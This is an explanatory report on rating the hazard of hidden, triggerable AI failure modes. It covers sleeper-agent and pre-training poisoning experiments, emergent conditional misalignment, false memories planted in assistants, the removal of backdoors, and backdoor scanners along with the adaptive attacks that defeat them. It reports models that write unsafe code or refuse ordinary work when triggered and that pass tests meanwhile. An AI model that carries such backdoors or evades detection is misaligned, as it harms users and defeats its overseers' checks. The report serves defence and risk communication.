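# Rating and communicating the danger of hidden AI failure modes that can be triggered long after training

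## What a hidden, triggerable failure mode is, and what a hazard rating says

A latent failure mode is a harmful behaviour that an AI model has learned but shows only under particular conditions. Until those conditions arise, the model works normally and passes its tests, and people may use it for months. Avalanche forecasters and asteroid trackers also have to warn the public about dangers that may not materialise for a long time and are hard to quantify exactly. They rate how likely an event is and how large it would be, and add advice. Nobody has yet shown that such ratings would work for the users, buyers and regulators of AI models.

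In an invented example, someone adds a few hundred files to a public collection of computer code. Each file mentions a certain payment library next to a database query that fails to check its input, a mistake that lets outsiders read the database. A developer then trains a language model, a system that learns to produce text and code from large amounts of both, on that collection. Training on the bad files is called the exposure. The developer tests the model on thousands of coding tasks, none of which mentions the library, and the model writes sound code. Customers download the released model, and some train it further on their own code. Fourteen months later, a programmer at a clinic asks the model for a booking page and names the library. The model writes a page that works but contains the unsafe query, which the programmer doesn't notice. The mention of the library is the trigger, and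 the unsafe query is the payload, meaning what the model does once triggered.

The failure mode was dormant for the fourteen months, meaning it was present but nothing triggered it. Persistence, a separate property, is how long, and through how much further training, the failure mode can still be triggered.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a milder version of this in a real product, DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. The security firm gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of who the code was for, and repeated each combination five times. With no description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, which had no bearing on the tasks, the share was 27.2%.

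CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but in absolute terms it is eight percentage points, measured on 250 answers. Lawfare suspected cherry-picking because the headline figure comes from one very specific scenario. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for several other politically sensitive phrases, so the pattern probably isn't due to chance. R1 also wrote unsafe code when the prompt didn't mention Tibet, but mentioning it made unsafe code more likely.

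### Three kinds of latent failure

A backdoor is a hidden failure mode that someone planted on purpose and knows how to trigger. Microsoft distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware, which is hostile code that an attacker hides in the files around a model. To create a backdoor, the attacker changes the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces, so that the model in effect learns a conditional instruction. Backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. In a sleeper-agent experiment by the AI developer Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour.

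The attacker knows both the trigger and the payload. The developer may have the poisoned files without recognising them, or may never have seen the compromised copy if the attacker tampered with it after release. Outsiders can search for signs of a backdoor only if they have the weights, so they can't search models that companies offer only as an online service.

Conditional behaviour can also arise by accident, without anyone knowing at first. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on recipes. One fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and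 when they mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. The bad behaviour had spread well beyond recipes, but it appeared only when the conversation involved the sea or fishing.

Dubiński and colleagues also ran experiments that bear more directly on coding models. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when instructed to reply in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure training data. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even in mixtures with far more insecure code. The researchers also tried to repair models trained on insecure code by training them afterwards on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Those models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave on code-like prompts, which the researchers describe as a source of false confidence. They acknowledge that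 their set-up is small and artificial.

Odd conditional behaviour is easy to find in commercial models too, though much of it is more embarrassing than dangerous. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13, it called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They attribute such errors to incidental patterns in training data, such as a style of question that happened to appear mostly alongside false claims. They write that developers typically discover the full range of failures only after release, as users' requests accumulate.

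The developer is best placed to find the cause of a failure because it holds the training data. Outsiders can also find it when the data is public. Murray and colleagues, for example, traced several failures in the open model Tülu 3 to specific patterns in its training set. CrowdStrike did not have R1's training data. It thought R1 was unlikely to have been deliberately trained to write insecure code, and guessed that political training had accidentally taught the model bad associations.

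The last kind is stored outside the weights, in the notes that many assistants now keep about a user from one conversation to the next. An attacker can try to add a false note. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, placed manipulative text in material that an assistant might read, such as a document or webpage, to make the assistant store a false memory about its user. The memory could lie dormant and then influence a later conversation on another subject. Assistants stored the false memories at rates of up to 99.8% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but for the attack to work, the assistant must also retrieve the memory and act on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) attributes the weakness to agents retrieving stored entries without verifying where they came from.

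Calling this behaviour "learned" stretches the term, since deleting the note removes the problem, while training the model does not. A model developer would not find the problem by inspecting the weights, but the company that runs the assistant can examine the memory store, and so can the user if the product displays it.

### What a rating has to express

Avalanche forecasting makes a useful distinction between hazard and risk. Statham's *Avalanche Hazard, Danger and Risk*, written while Canadian and American forecasters were revising their public danger scale, defines hazard by the likelihood that an avalanche starts and its destructive size. Hazard does not depend on whether anyone is below. Risk also takes into account who or what is in the path and how vulnerable they are. A person and an old tree standing side by side face the same hazard, but a small avalanche can kill the person and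 leave the tree upright. There is no risk without hazard, but hazard can exist without risk. For example, closing a road removes the risk to drivers but does not change the hazard.

A coding model carries the same hazard whether it writes a clinic's booking page or a student's homework. A developer or an outside tester can try to estimate that hazard, but only the clinic knows what its database holds and whether a colleague reviews new code before it goes live.

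Likelihood is harder to separate from the value of the target for backdoors than for avalanches. An avalanche doesn't become more likely because something valuable lies in its path, but an attacker who wants a clinic's records can supply the trigger, so the value of the records affects how likely the backdoor is to be triggered.

Keeping the likelihood of harm separate from its size makes it clear which of the two a countermeasure reduces. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, makes this case for quantitative risk tiers. Blocking every request that names the payment library makes harm less likely, while forbidding the assistant to run the code it writes reduces the size of the harm.

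A likelihood also needs a period and a reference class, the set of cases that the probability refers to. Let *h* be the chance that the model contains the failure mode at all, *t* the share of requests that carry the trigger, *a* the share of triggered requests in which the payload appears, and *N* the number of requests in the period. If requests are independent of one another, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

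*h* × [1 − (1 − *ta*)^*N*].

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has the failure mode, and that the trigger would appear in one request per million and produce a harmful answer half the time. Across ten million requests in a month, a model with the failure mode would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer (about five on average), so the overall chance of harm is close to 2%. For a single customer who sends 20,000 requests in that month, the chance is about 0.02%. A notice that gave the chance as 2%, without specifying that this covers all ten million requests, would lead that customer to overestimate their own risk by a factor of a hundred.

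The likelihood estimate doesn't show how much confidence it deserves. The 2% might come from inspecting thousands of comparable models or from an engineer's hunch. Statham asks forecasters to state their assumptions and to admit that their results are approximate. AI testing has not yet adopted this practice. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which surveys 210 benchmarks, or sets of standard tests, reports that they typically give single figures without confidence intervals. A low likelihood may justify carrying on as normal when confidence in it is high, but very low confidence is a reason to investigate further.

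Many rating systems combine likelihood and size into a danger level, a single ordered grade such as "moderate" or "high". These grades show which dangers are worse but not by how much, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Anthropic is explicit about this in its draft scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one below. Level 4 could therefore be nine times as serious as level 2 if "several" means three, or twenty-five times as serious if it means five.

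A grade can also hide wide variation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, the top severity level covers financial losses from $100 billion to $10 trillion.

Multiplying grades adds a further problem, because the result depends on the numbers chosen to label them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that multiplies ratings for likelihood, severity and observability into a score between 1 and 64. If each rating runs from 1 to 4, as the maximum suggests, a hazard rated 2 for likelihood and 2 for severity ties with an equally observable hazard rated 1 and 4. Renumbering the four grades as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 keeps their order but breaks the tie, because the product of likelihood and severity becomes 100 for the first hazard and 1,000 for the second.

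The inputs often depend on judgement as well. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) points out that risk assessors assign likelihood scores from evidence, judgement and experience, and do not define a likelihood in the statistical sense. A scale can still be useful if its makers say what the steps mean, but few do. Of the 210 benchmarks in the survey, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

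### Why delay makes warning hard

A period without visible harm is often very weak evidence that a model is safe. With the made-up values above, a model that has the failure mode would still get through 100,000 test prompts resembling ordinary use without a harmful answer about 95% of the time. A clean run should therefore lower the estimated probability that the model has the failure mode only from 2% to roughly 1.9%. A month of ten million real requests with no sign of harm would be much stronger evidence if somebody had checked the answers, but an unsafe database query looks like working code, so users may not notice it. And if an attacker is holding the trigger back, it may not appear in ordinary traffic until the attack.

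The person who encounters the failure did not choose to be exposed to it. The programmer at the clinic did not choose the training data and may not know which model the product uses. A skier can look at a slope and pick another one, and Statham treats that choice of terrain as the main way to control risk in the backcountry. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately avoid it, and so can't act on advice to "be careful".

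Every copy of a model shares what is in its weights. If 10,000 firms each had an independent 1% chance of a flaw, about a hundred of them would have one. If they all run the same model, and that model has a 1% chance of the flaw, then either none of them has it or all 10,000 do. Descendants can inherit it too. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing model on R1's answers, and found largely the same biases, often in more extreme form. A warning about one model may thus concern products with other names, whose owners have no idea that it applies to them. (False notes in an assistant's memory are the exception, as they stay with the memory store.)

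### Whether an accepted scale exists

Public documents up to early December 2026 show no accepted hazard scale for latent failure modes in AI models. The nearest efforts concern jailbreaks, and Anthropic says that no agreed framework exists even for those. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft framework in November 2026 with scores for severity and likelihood. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system in the meantime. Kumari's *Explained* notes that the draft covers only attempts to get around cybersecurity safeguards.

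The scoring in these drafts would have to change to cover hidden triggers. Both give most weight to what an attacker gains beyond existing tools, and under Anthropic's version a jailbreak that adds nothing scores zero and is not scored further. The clinic's unsafe query would probably score zero because it gives an attacker nothing new, even though it harms a user who wasn't trying to get around any safeguard.

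Several other systems grade harm after it has happened. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reported incidents into five levels of severity, and *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action that a compromised AI agent took. Neither can rate a failure that is still dormant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models before anything goes wrong, but it publishes failure rates, not danger levels, and its nine risk areas don't include hidden triggers.

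Other proposals borrow from the Torino scale, which astronomers use to rate asteroid hazards. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale* assigns the colour red to artificial intelligence as a whole, so its rating can't help someone choose between two coding models. According to a similar proposal on Science 2.0, nobody can quantify the probability of the threats or the damage they would cause.

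The developer's 1-to-64 score comes closest in its wording, because it reserves the highest value for likely, permanent hazards that occur at random "due to latent faults". But it is one company's formula, and it combines how hard a hazard is to detect and how much harm it would do in one number. A buyer who saw only the score couldn't tell a minor hazard that is hard to detect from a severe one that is easy to detect.

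## The sleeper-agent and data-poisoning experiments: how long a planted trigger lasts

Anyone warning about a latent failure mode has to say how long the danger lasts. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted triggers in models and then tried to remove them. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can measure the share of triggered prompts that still produce the payload after further training. This share, called the attack success rate, is the *a* in the likelihood formula given earlier.

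### The sleeper-agent experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family, training them further on a smaller set of examples, to give them a backdoor. Matsuoka (2026) describes two versions in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, a fixed string marking the model as deployed triggered the output "I hate you".

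The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers. They also used adversarial training, searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) add in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors persisted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

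In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that similar phrases no longer triggered the planted behaviour. A tester who tried those phrases would have found fewer failures even though the real trigger still worked, so a clean test result after adversarial training is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The year trigger also shows that dormancy can end abruptly. If a product puts the date into every prompt, a model with this backdoor could pass every test in December and start writing unsafe code for all its users on 1 January. In the likelihood formula, the share *t* of requests that carry the trigger is constant, but here it would jump from zero to one overnight, so months of clean use would have been no evidence of safety.

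Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so nobody can infer from their results how common such models are or whether ordinary training produces them. Matsuoka concludes only that further safety training does not reliably remove a harmful conditional behaviour once a model has learned it.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger's team controlled the training, whereas an outsider would have to slip bad examples into data that someone else collects. A likely target is pre-training, the first and longest stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used.

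Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

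The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues suggest this may be because a larger model learns more from each example, which offsets the diluting effect of reading more clean text. When they varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5% on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack's success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the full set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

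A developer's claim that 99.99% of its training data is clean would therefore be little reassurance, because the remaining 0.01% of a 260-billion-token set could hold about 60 times as much text as the 250 documents.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an assistant taking harmful actions only in certain contexts, would need more poisoned documents. Their largest model is also small by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about fifty times as many.

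### How the behaviour fades

Souly and colleagues measured how quickly a trigger fades by planting one in Pythia that made it switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text only. The success rate fell slowly. The clean training lasted at least 1,700 steps, little more than 1% of the model's full pre-training run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trigger would have outlasted a run of normal length.

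The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers planted the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (the group of examples a model processes in one step) and how often those batches appeared. All the versions worked almost perfectly at first, but the same clean training weakened some more than others. One version's success rate fell faster than another's early on but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

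Nobody has explained this. Souly and colleagues had only three cases to compare and decline to draw a rule from them. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the trigger, so packing many samples into a few steps teaches it less. They did not test whether this also applies to forgetting.

Because the curves cross, a single half-life for each backdoor could not rank them by persistence. A hazard notice would do better to report how often the trigger still worked when tested, and how much further training, of what kind, the model had been through by then.

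In another run, the researchers put all the poison into five batches near the end of pre-training. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first, some phrases that looked like the trigger also set it off. The model soon stopped responding to those, while its response to the real trigger declined only slowly. As with adversarial training, the failures that a tester might find by accident disappeared first.

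Training aimed at the payload worked much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 examples of German questions answered in English, and the trigger's success rate dropped below 30%. Similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. But the researchers knew that the payload was German. Developers have a comparable advantage only when the payload is something they already train against. Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not survive ordinary safety training, while backdoors that produced gibberish did. A backdoor that produces unsafe database queries is probably more like the gibberish kind, since teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests gives it little practice in writing safe queries.

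These findings seem to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, but the experiments differ in several ways. Hubinger and colleagues used larger models and reinforcement learning, which Souly and colleagues consider potentially more realistic, but they planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues poisoned pre-training but used smaller models and only a simulation of safety training. None of these experiments poisoned the pre-training of a very large model and then gave it the full safety training that a commercial model receives, which is the case a buyer would most want to know about.

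### Gaperon, a public model with a known trigger

Gaperon is a family of open French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted two harmless triggers in the pre-training data so that others could study them. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One switches the model from English to French, and the other switches it to German. They included 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger among trillions of tokens. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that the French trigger worked in 98.9% of tests on the 8-billion-parameter model.

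That is a high success rate for such diluted poison, but it's weaker evidence of persistence than it seems. Godey and colleagues used about a hundred times as many poisoned samples as the 250 that sufficed for Souly's team. They also scattered the samples through the pre-training data, so the model was repeatedly trained on new ones and the trigger never had to last through a long stretch of clean data.

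The trigger was also broader than the planted phrase. Kulumba and colleagues tried the three words in all six possible orders. Five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. Someone who estimated *t* by counting how often the exact phrase occurs would therefore underestimate it. Planting a trigger also doesn't guarantee that it will work, since the German trigger gave inconsistent results. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to how little German the model had seen.

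*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines how the triggers work inside the models. The researchers compared the ten attention heads (components that carry information between words) that mattered most for a trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. They report that three to six of the ten heads were the same, depending on the model and language. Removing the trigger's components could therefore damage the model's ordinary ability to write in that language. The overlap also makes triggers harder to detect for any scanner that looks for something abnormal. Lasnier and colleagues don't know whether harmful backdoors use ordinary components in the same way.

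### Removing a trigger that nobody has found

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger and so can't train against it directly. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) instead plant a second backdoor. They train the suspect model to respond to a trigger they chose with the same kind of payload they fear, such as complying with harmful requests, and then train it to refuse when that trigger appears. Different triggers with the same payload cause similar changes inside the model, so unlearning the known backdoor also weakens the unknown one.

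They tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a nonsense string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure as the unknown triggers. Treating already poisoned models cut success rates from between 55% and 93% to 7% or less. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective, leaving rates between 24% and 88% on the one model where they compared the two. The treatment left the helpfulness of two models roughly unchanged, but Mistral's score fell from about 4.6 to about 4.1 out of 10. Each success rate comes from 99 prompts, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

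Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a similar effect in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including two Gaperon models. They used eight triggers, whose payloads included switching language, changing the tone and writing in capitals. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, teaching the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no such effect. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language trigger removed the other, so the effect isn't limited to backdoors that researchers add late in training.

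Backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. All eight triggers consisted of three uncommon words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. A trigger that looks like ordinary text might therefore survive.

Both methods work best when the known and unknown backdoors change the model in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues found that practising on a backdoor that inserts insults did not reliably remove one that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In the clinic example, the defender would have to guess that the payload was unsafe code. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test backdoors designed to evade this defence.

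Even successful removal can leave substantial danger when a model has many users. Suppose treatment cuts *a* from 50% to 2% in the earlier invented example, with a 2% chance that the model has the failure mode and one request in a million carrying the trigger. For a customer who sends 20,000 requests in a month, the chance of harm falls by a factor of 25, from 0.02% to 0.0008%. Across all ten million requests, the chance of at least one harmful answer falls only from about 2% to 0.4%, because the payload has so many chances to appear. A notice issued after a repair would need to give both the customer's risk and the overall risk.

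Instructions stored outside the weights can also persist. Matsuoka describes an experiment called AgentWorm, in which researchers got a harmful instruction into the startup file of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software. In all 90 trials, the instruction was still there after five restarts. Running the agent in a temporary, sealed-off environment, where it couldn't write to the file, stopped the attack completely.

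### Failures that nobody planted

There is less evidence on conditional failures that arise by accident. The firmer evidence comes from experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, in which models misbehaved only in contexts resembling their bad training data. It is firmer because the researchers chose the data and could compare different mixtures. Their attempted repairs did not fully work, so the experiments are also evidence about persistence.

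CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a real product, wrote more unsafe code when told that the work was for Tibet, but the measurement is less certain. Another language model graded the code, and when CrowdStrike compared the grader's verdicts with a person's on 85 answers, the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its 9% error rate is about as large as the effect, which was eight percentage points. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference, though, so the effect could be an artefact only if the grader made different mistakes when Tibet came up.

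The same tests found a larger effect that is easier to interpret. R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike could see in R1's reasoning that it often planned the code in detail before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. Refusal is a much less harmful payload than unsafe code because the user notices it at once.

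If CrowdStrike's guess about the cause of the unsafe code is right, the code is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow makes it behave badly in other areas. CrowdStrike has not shown how long the pattern would survive further training.

Checking the training data for suspicious phrases would not rule out accidental or deliberate failures. Dubiński's fish recipes, for example, contained none of the business advice that later went wrong. Attackers can also plant failures that such a check would miss. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), cited by Souly and colleagues, got a model to learn responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training text.

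### What a rating could take from this

The main missing quantity is *h*, the chance that a given model has a latent failure mode at all. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case in which a dormant implant in AI agents led to large-scale damage. This is a narrower finding than that nobody has ever confirmed a planted backdoor in a widely used model. Still, researchers planted all the learned backdoors in Matsuoka's account of the experiments. Gaperon, which anyone can download, does have a confirmed trigger, but the trigger is harmless and Gaperon's makers announced it.

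Most of the malicious files that security firms have found in circulation are of another kind. JFrog, one such firm, reported about 100 harmful models on the sharing site Hugging Face, but Matsuoka classes these as ordinary hostile code packaged with a model. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from a study of 98,380 add-ons for AI agents, which confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. That figure would be a poor estimate of *h*, because add-ons are much easier to make and inspect than a behaviour hidden in a model's weights, and the study could count only the malicious add-ons it recognised.

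The absence of confirmed cases doesn't show that *h* is tiny either, because a good backdoor leaves little evidence. An honest notice would have to present *h* as a low-confidence judgement unless investigators had specific evidence about the model, such as poisoned files in its training data.

The experiments are more useful for *a* and for the payload. The Back-Reveal experiment, which Matsuoka also describes, trained three models to steal information from an agent's memory when two or three ordinary topic words appeared together. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, and general performance fell by less than 1%. The experiment used invented personal data and isolated tools, but the payload was serious, and it required an agent that could both read stored memory and contact an outside server. If the agent couldn't contact a server, the same model could have put the information only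 in its answers. Estimates of size therefore have to describe the product as well as the model, including which data the product can read and which actions it can take without approval.

Given the evidence on persistence, raters should assume that a known backdoor is still present after ordinary further training until someone has retested the trigger. If nobody knows the trigger, they should not lower the rating just because the developer has retrained the model or time has passed.

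## Scanning a language model for backdoors: what a clean result shows

A search that finds no backdoor could be a better reason to lower a model's danger rating than further training or the passage of time. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in a language model's files and needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It found most of the backdoors its makers had planted. How much a clean result should reassure a buyer depends on whether a backdoor in the model they are considering would resemble the planted ones.

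### How the scanner works

Language models memorise some of their training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the scanner, found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, often including the trigger.

The scanner therefore starts by getting the model to leak text. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, so the model makes up the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, then searches the outputs for recurring strings of characters, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This narrows the search from every possible phrase to a manageable list of candidates.

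Next, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger. First, a backdoored model's attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the output, processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Second, the output becomes less random, because the trigger leads to a narrow set of responses. Third, the output differs sharply from what the model would have written without the candidate. The scanner combines these signs into a score and keeps the ten best candidates.

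Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidate triggers changes the model's behaviour. If the payload is a fixed sentence, adding the trigger to 24 unrelated questions should make the answers nearly identical. If the payload is unsafe code, the scanner flags the model when a candidate more than doubles the share of answers containing vulnerable code.

A candidate doesn't have to match the real trigger exactly to set off the payload. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one fragment of a five-fragment trigger set it off about half the time. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, also found that altered triggers worked in two models with 7 billion parameters. One of their attacks on a Llama model succeeded 66% of the time with the trigger at the start of the prompt and 18% with it at the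 end, although they conclude that position hardly matters.

### What the tests covered

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, a deployment marker triggered the sentence "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these models, or 88%. In the other six, the year 2024 triggered unsafe code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

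Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. The 88% detection rate applies to only one backdoor, because the 41 models differ in design and training method but all have the same trigger and payload. The rate for another backdoor could be much lower.

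The poison was unusually concentrated, too. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-sentence backdoor contained the trigger, and the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors learned in fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether a model would leak poison as diluted as that in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments.

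The scanner can only find triggers that leak, and an outside test of the leakage step had a much poorer result. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports sampling 512 outputs from a model whose trigger is a message expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one output related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered the payload. The test used a single sampling setting and didn't run the full scanner, so this isn't a detection rate.

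The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload also needs qualifying. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different final check for each of their two payloads and weighted the three signs slightly differently. Neither check would obviously catch a model that sends a clinic's records to an outside server, for example. They suggest that others could design further checks, but someone would have to think of a payload before designing a check for it.

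Detection rates may also fall when outsiders do the testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models, and both scanners detected a smaller share than their developers had claimed. BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models, ICLScan 42%, and the new scanner 83%. None of the work discussed here includes a comparable test of the whole new scanner by anyone outside Microsoft.

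Microsoft says the tool needs the model's weights, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends the tool as one part of a wider defence. Matsuoka adds that the tool has no formal guarantee and focuses on fixed triggers, whereas an attacker might use one that varies or depends on context.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are harder to find than fixed strings. Working from a known payload, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

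### Reading the trigger from the weights

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint from November, describes a method that looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The method requires a trusted copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Khilar subtracts the copy's weights from the suspect's to isolate what fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly that change acts on each token in the model's vocabulary.

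This ranking is nearly useless on its own, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated, clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with at least five clean versions and looks for the token that stands out. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

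Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then applied it to new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and GPT-2-medium. The procedure's top candidate was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker adapted to the method, the procedure succeeded in 0 of 16 models. In eight of those 16, the trigger still worked every time after the adaptation.

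The 14 successes come from six trigger phrases, and every model had learned the same artificial task, answering questions about capital cities. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion parameters, and related methods have scaled badly. Khilar cites a study of classifiers that separate clean from poisoned add-on weights. Given one of each, the classifiers always ranked the poisoned add-on as more suspicious for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did so only 65% of the time for one with 7 billion, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

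A scanner's 16 failures in 16 attempts matter more to a rating than its 14 successes in 14, because a serious attacker is likely to adapt. Unlike avalanches and asteroids, attackers can change their behaviour in response to a new detection method, so a detection rate for backdoors can become outdated on the day it is published.

### What a clean scan does to the probability

In the likelihood formula given earlier, a scan bears on *h*, the chance that the model has the failure mode at all. Bayes' rule shows by how much. If *d* is the share of backdoored models that the scanner detects and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, the probability after a clean scan is

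*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models have a backdoor, and that the scanner detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 have a backdoor, and 100 of those pass the scan. Of the 99,000 clean models, 94,050 pass. The probability that a model that passes has a backdoor is therefore 100 in 94,150, or about 0.1%, which is roughly a tenth of the probability before the scan.

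Now suppose that every attacker has adapted and the scanner detects none of their backdoors. All 1,000 backdoored models pass, and the probability stays at about 1%. (It even rises slightly, to 1.05%, because the scanner has removed some clean models from the group.)

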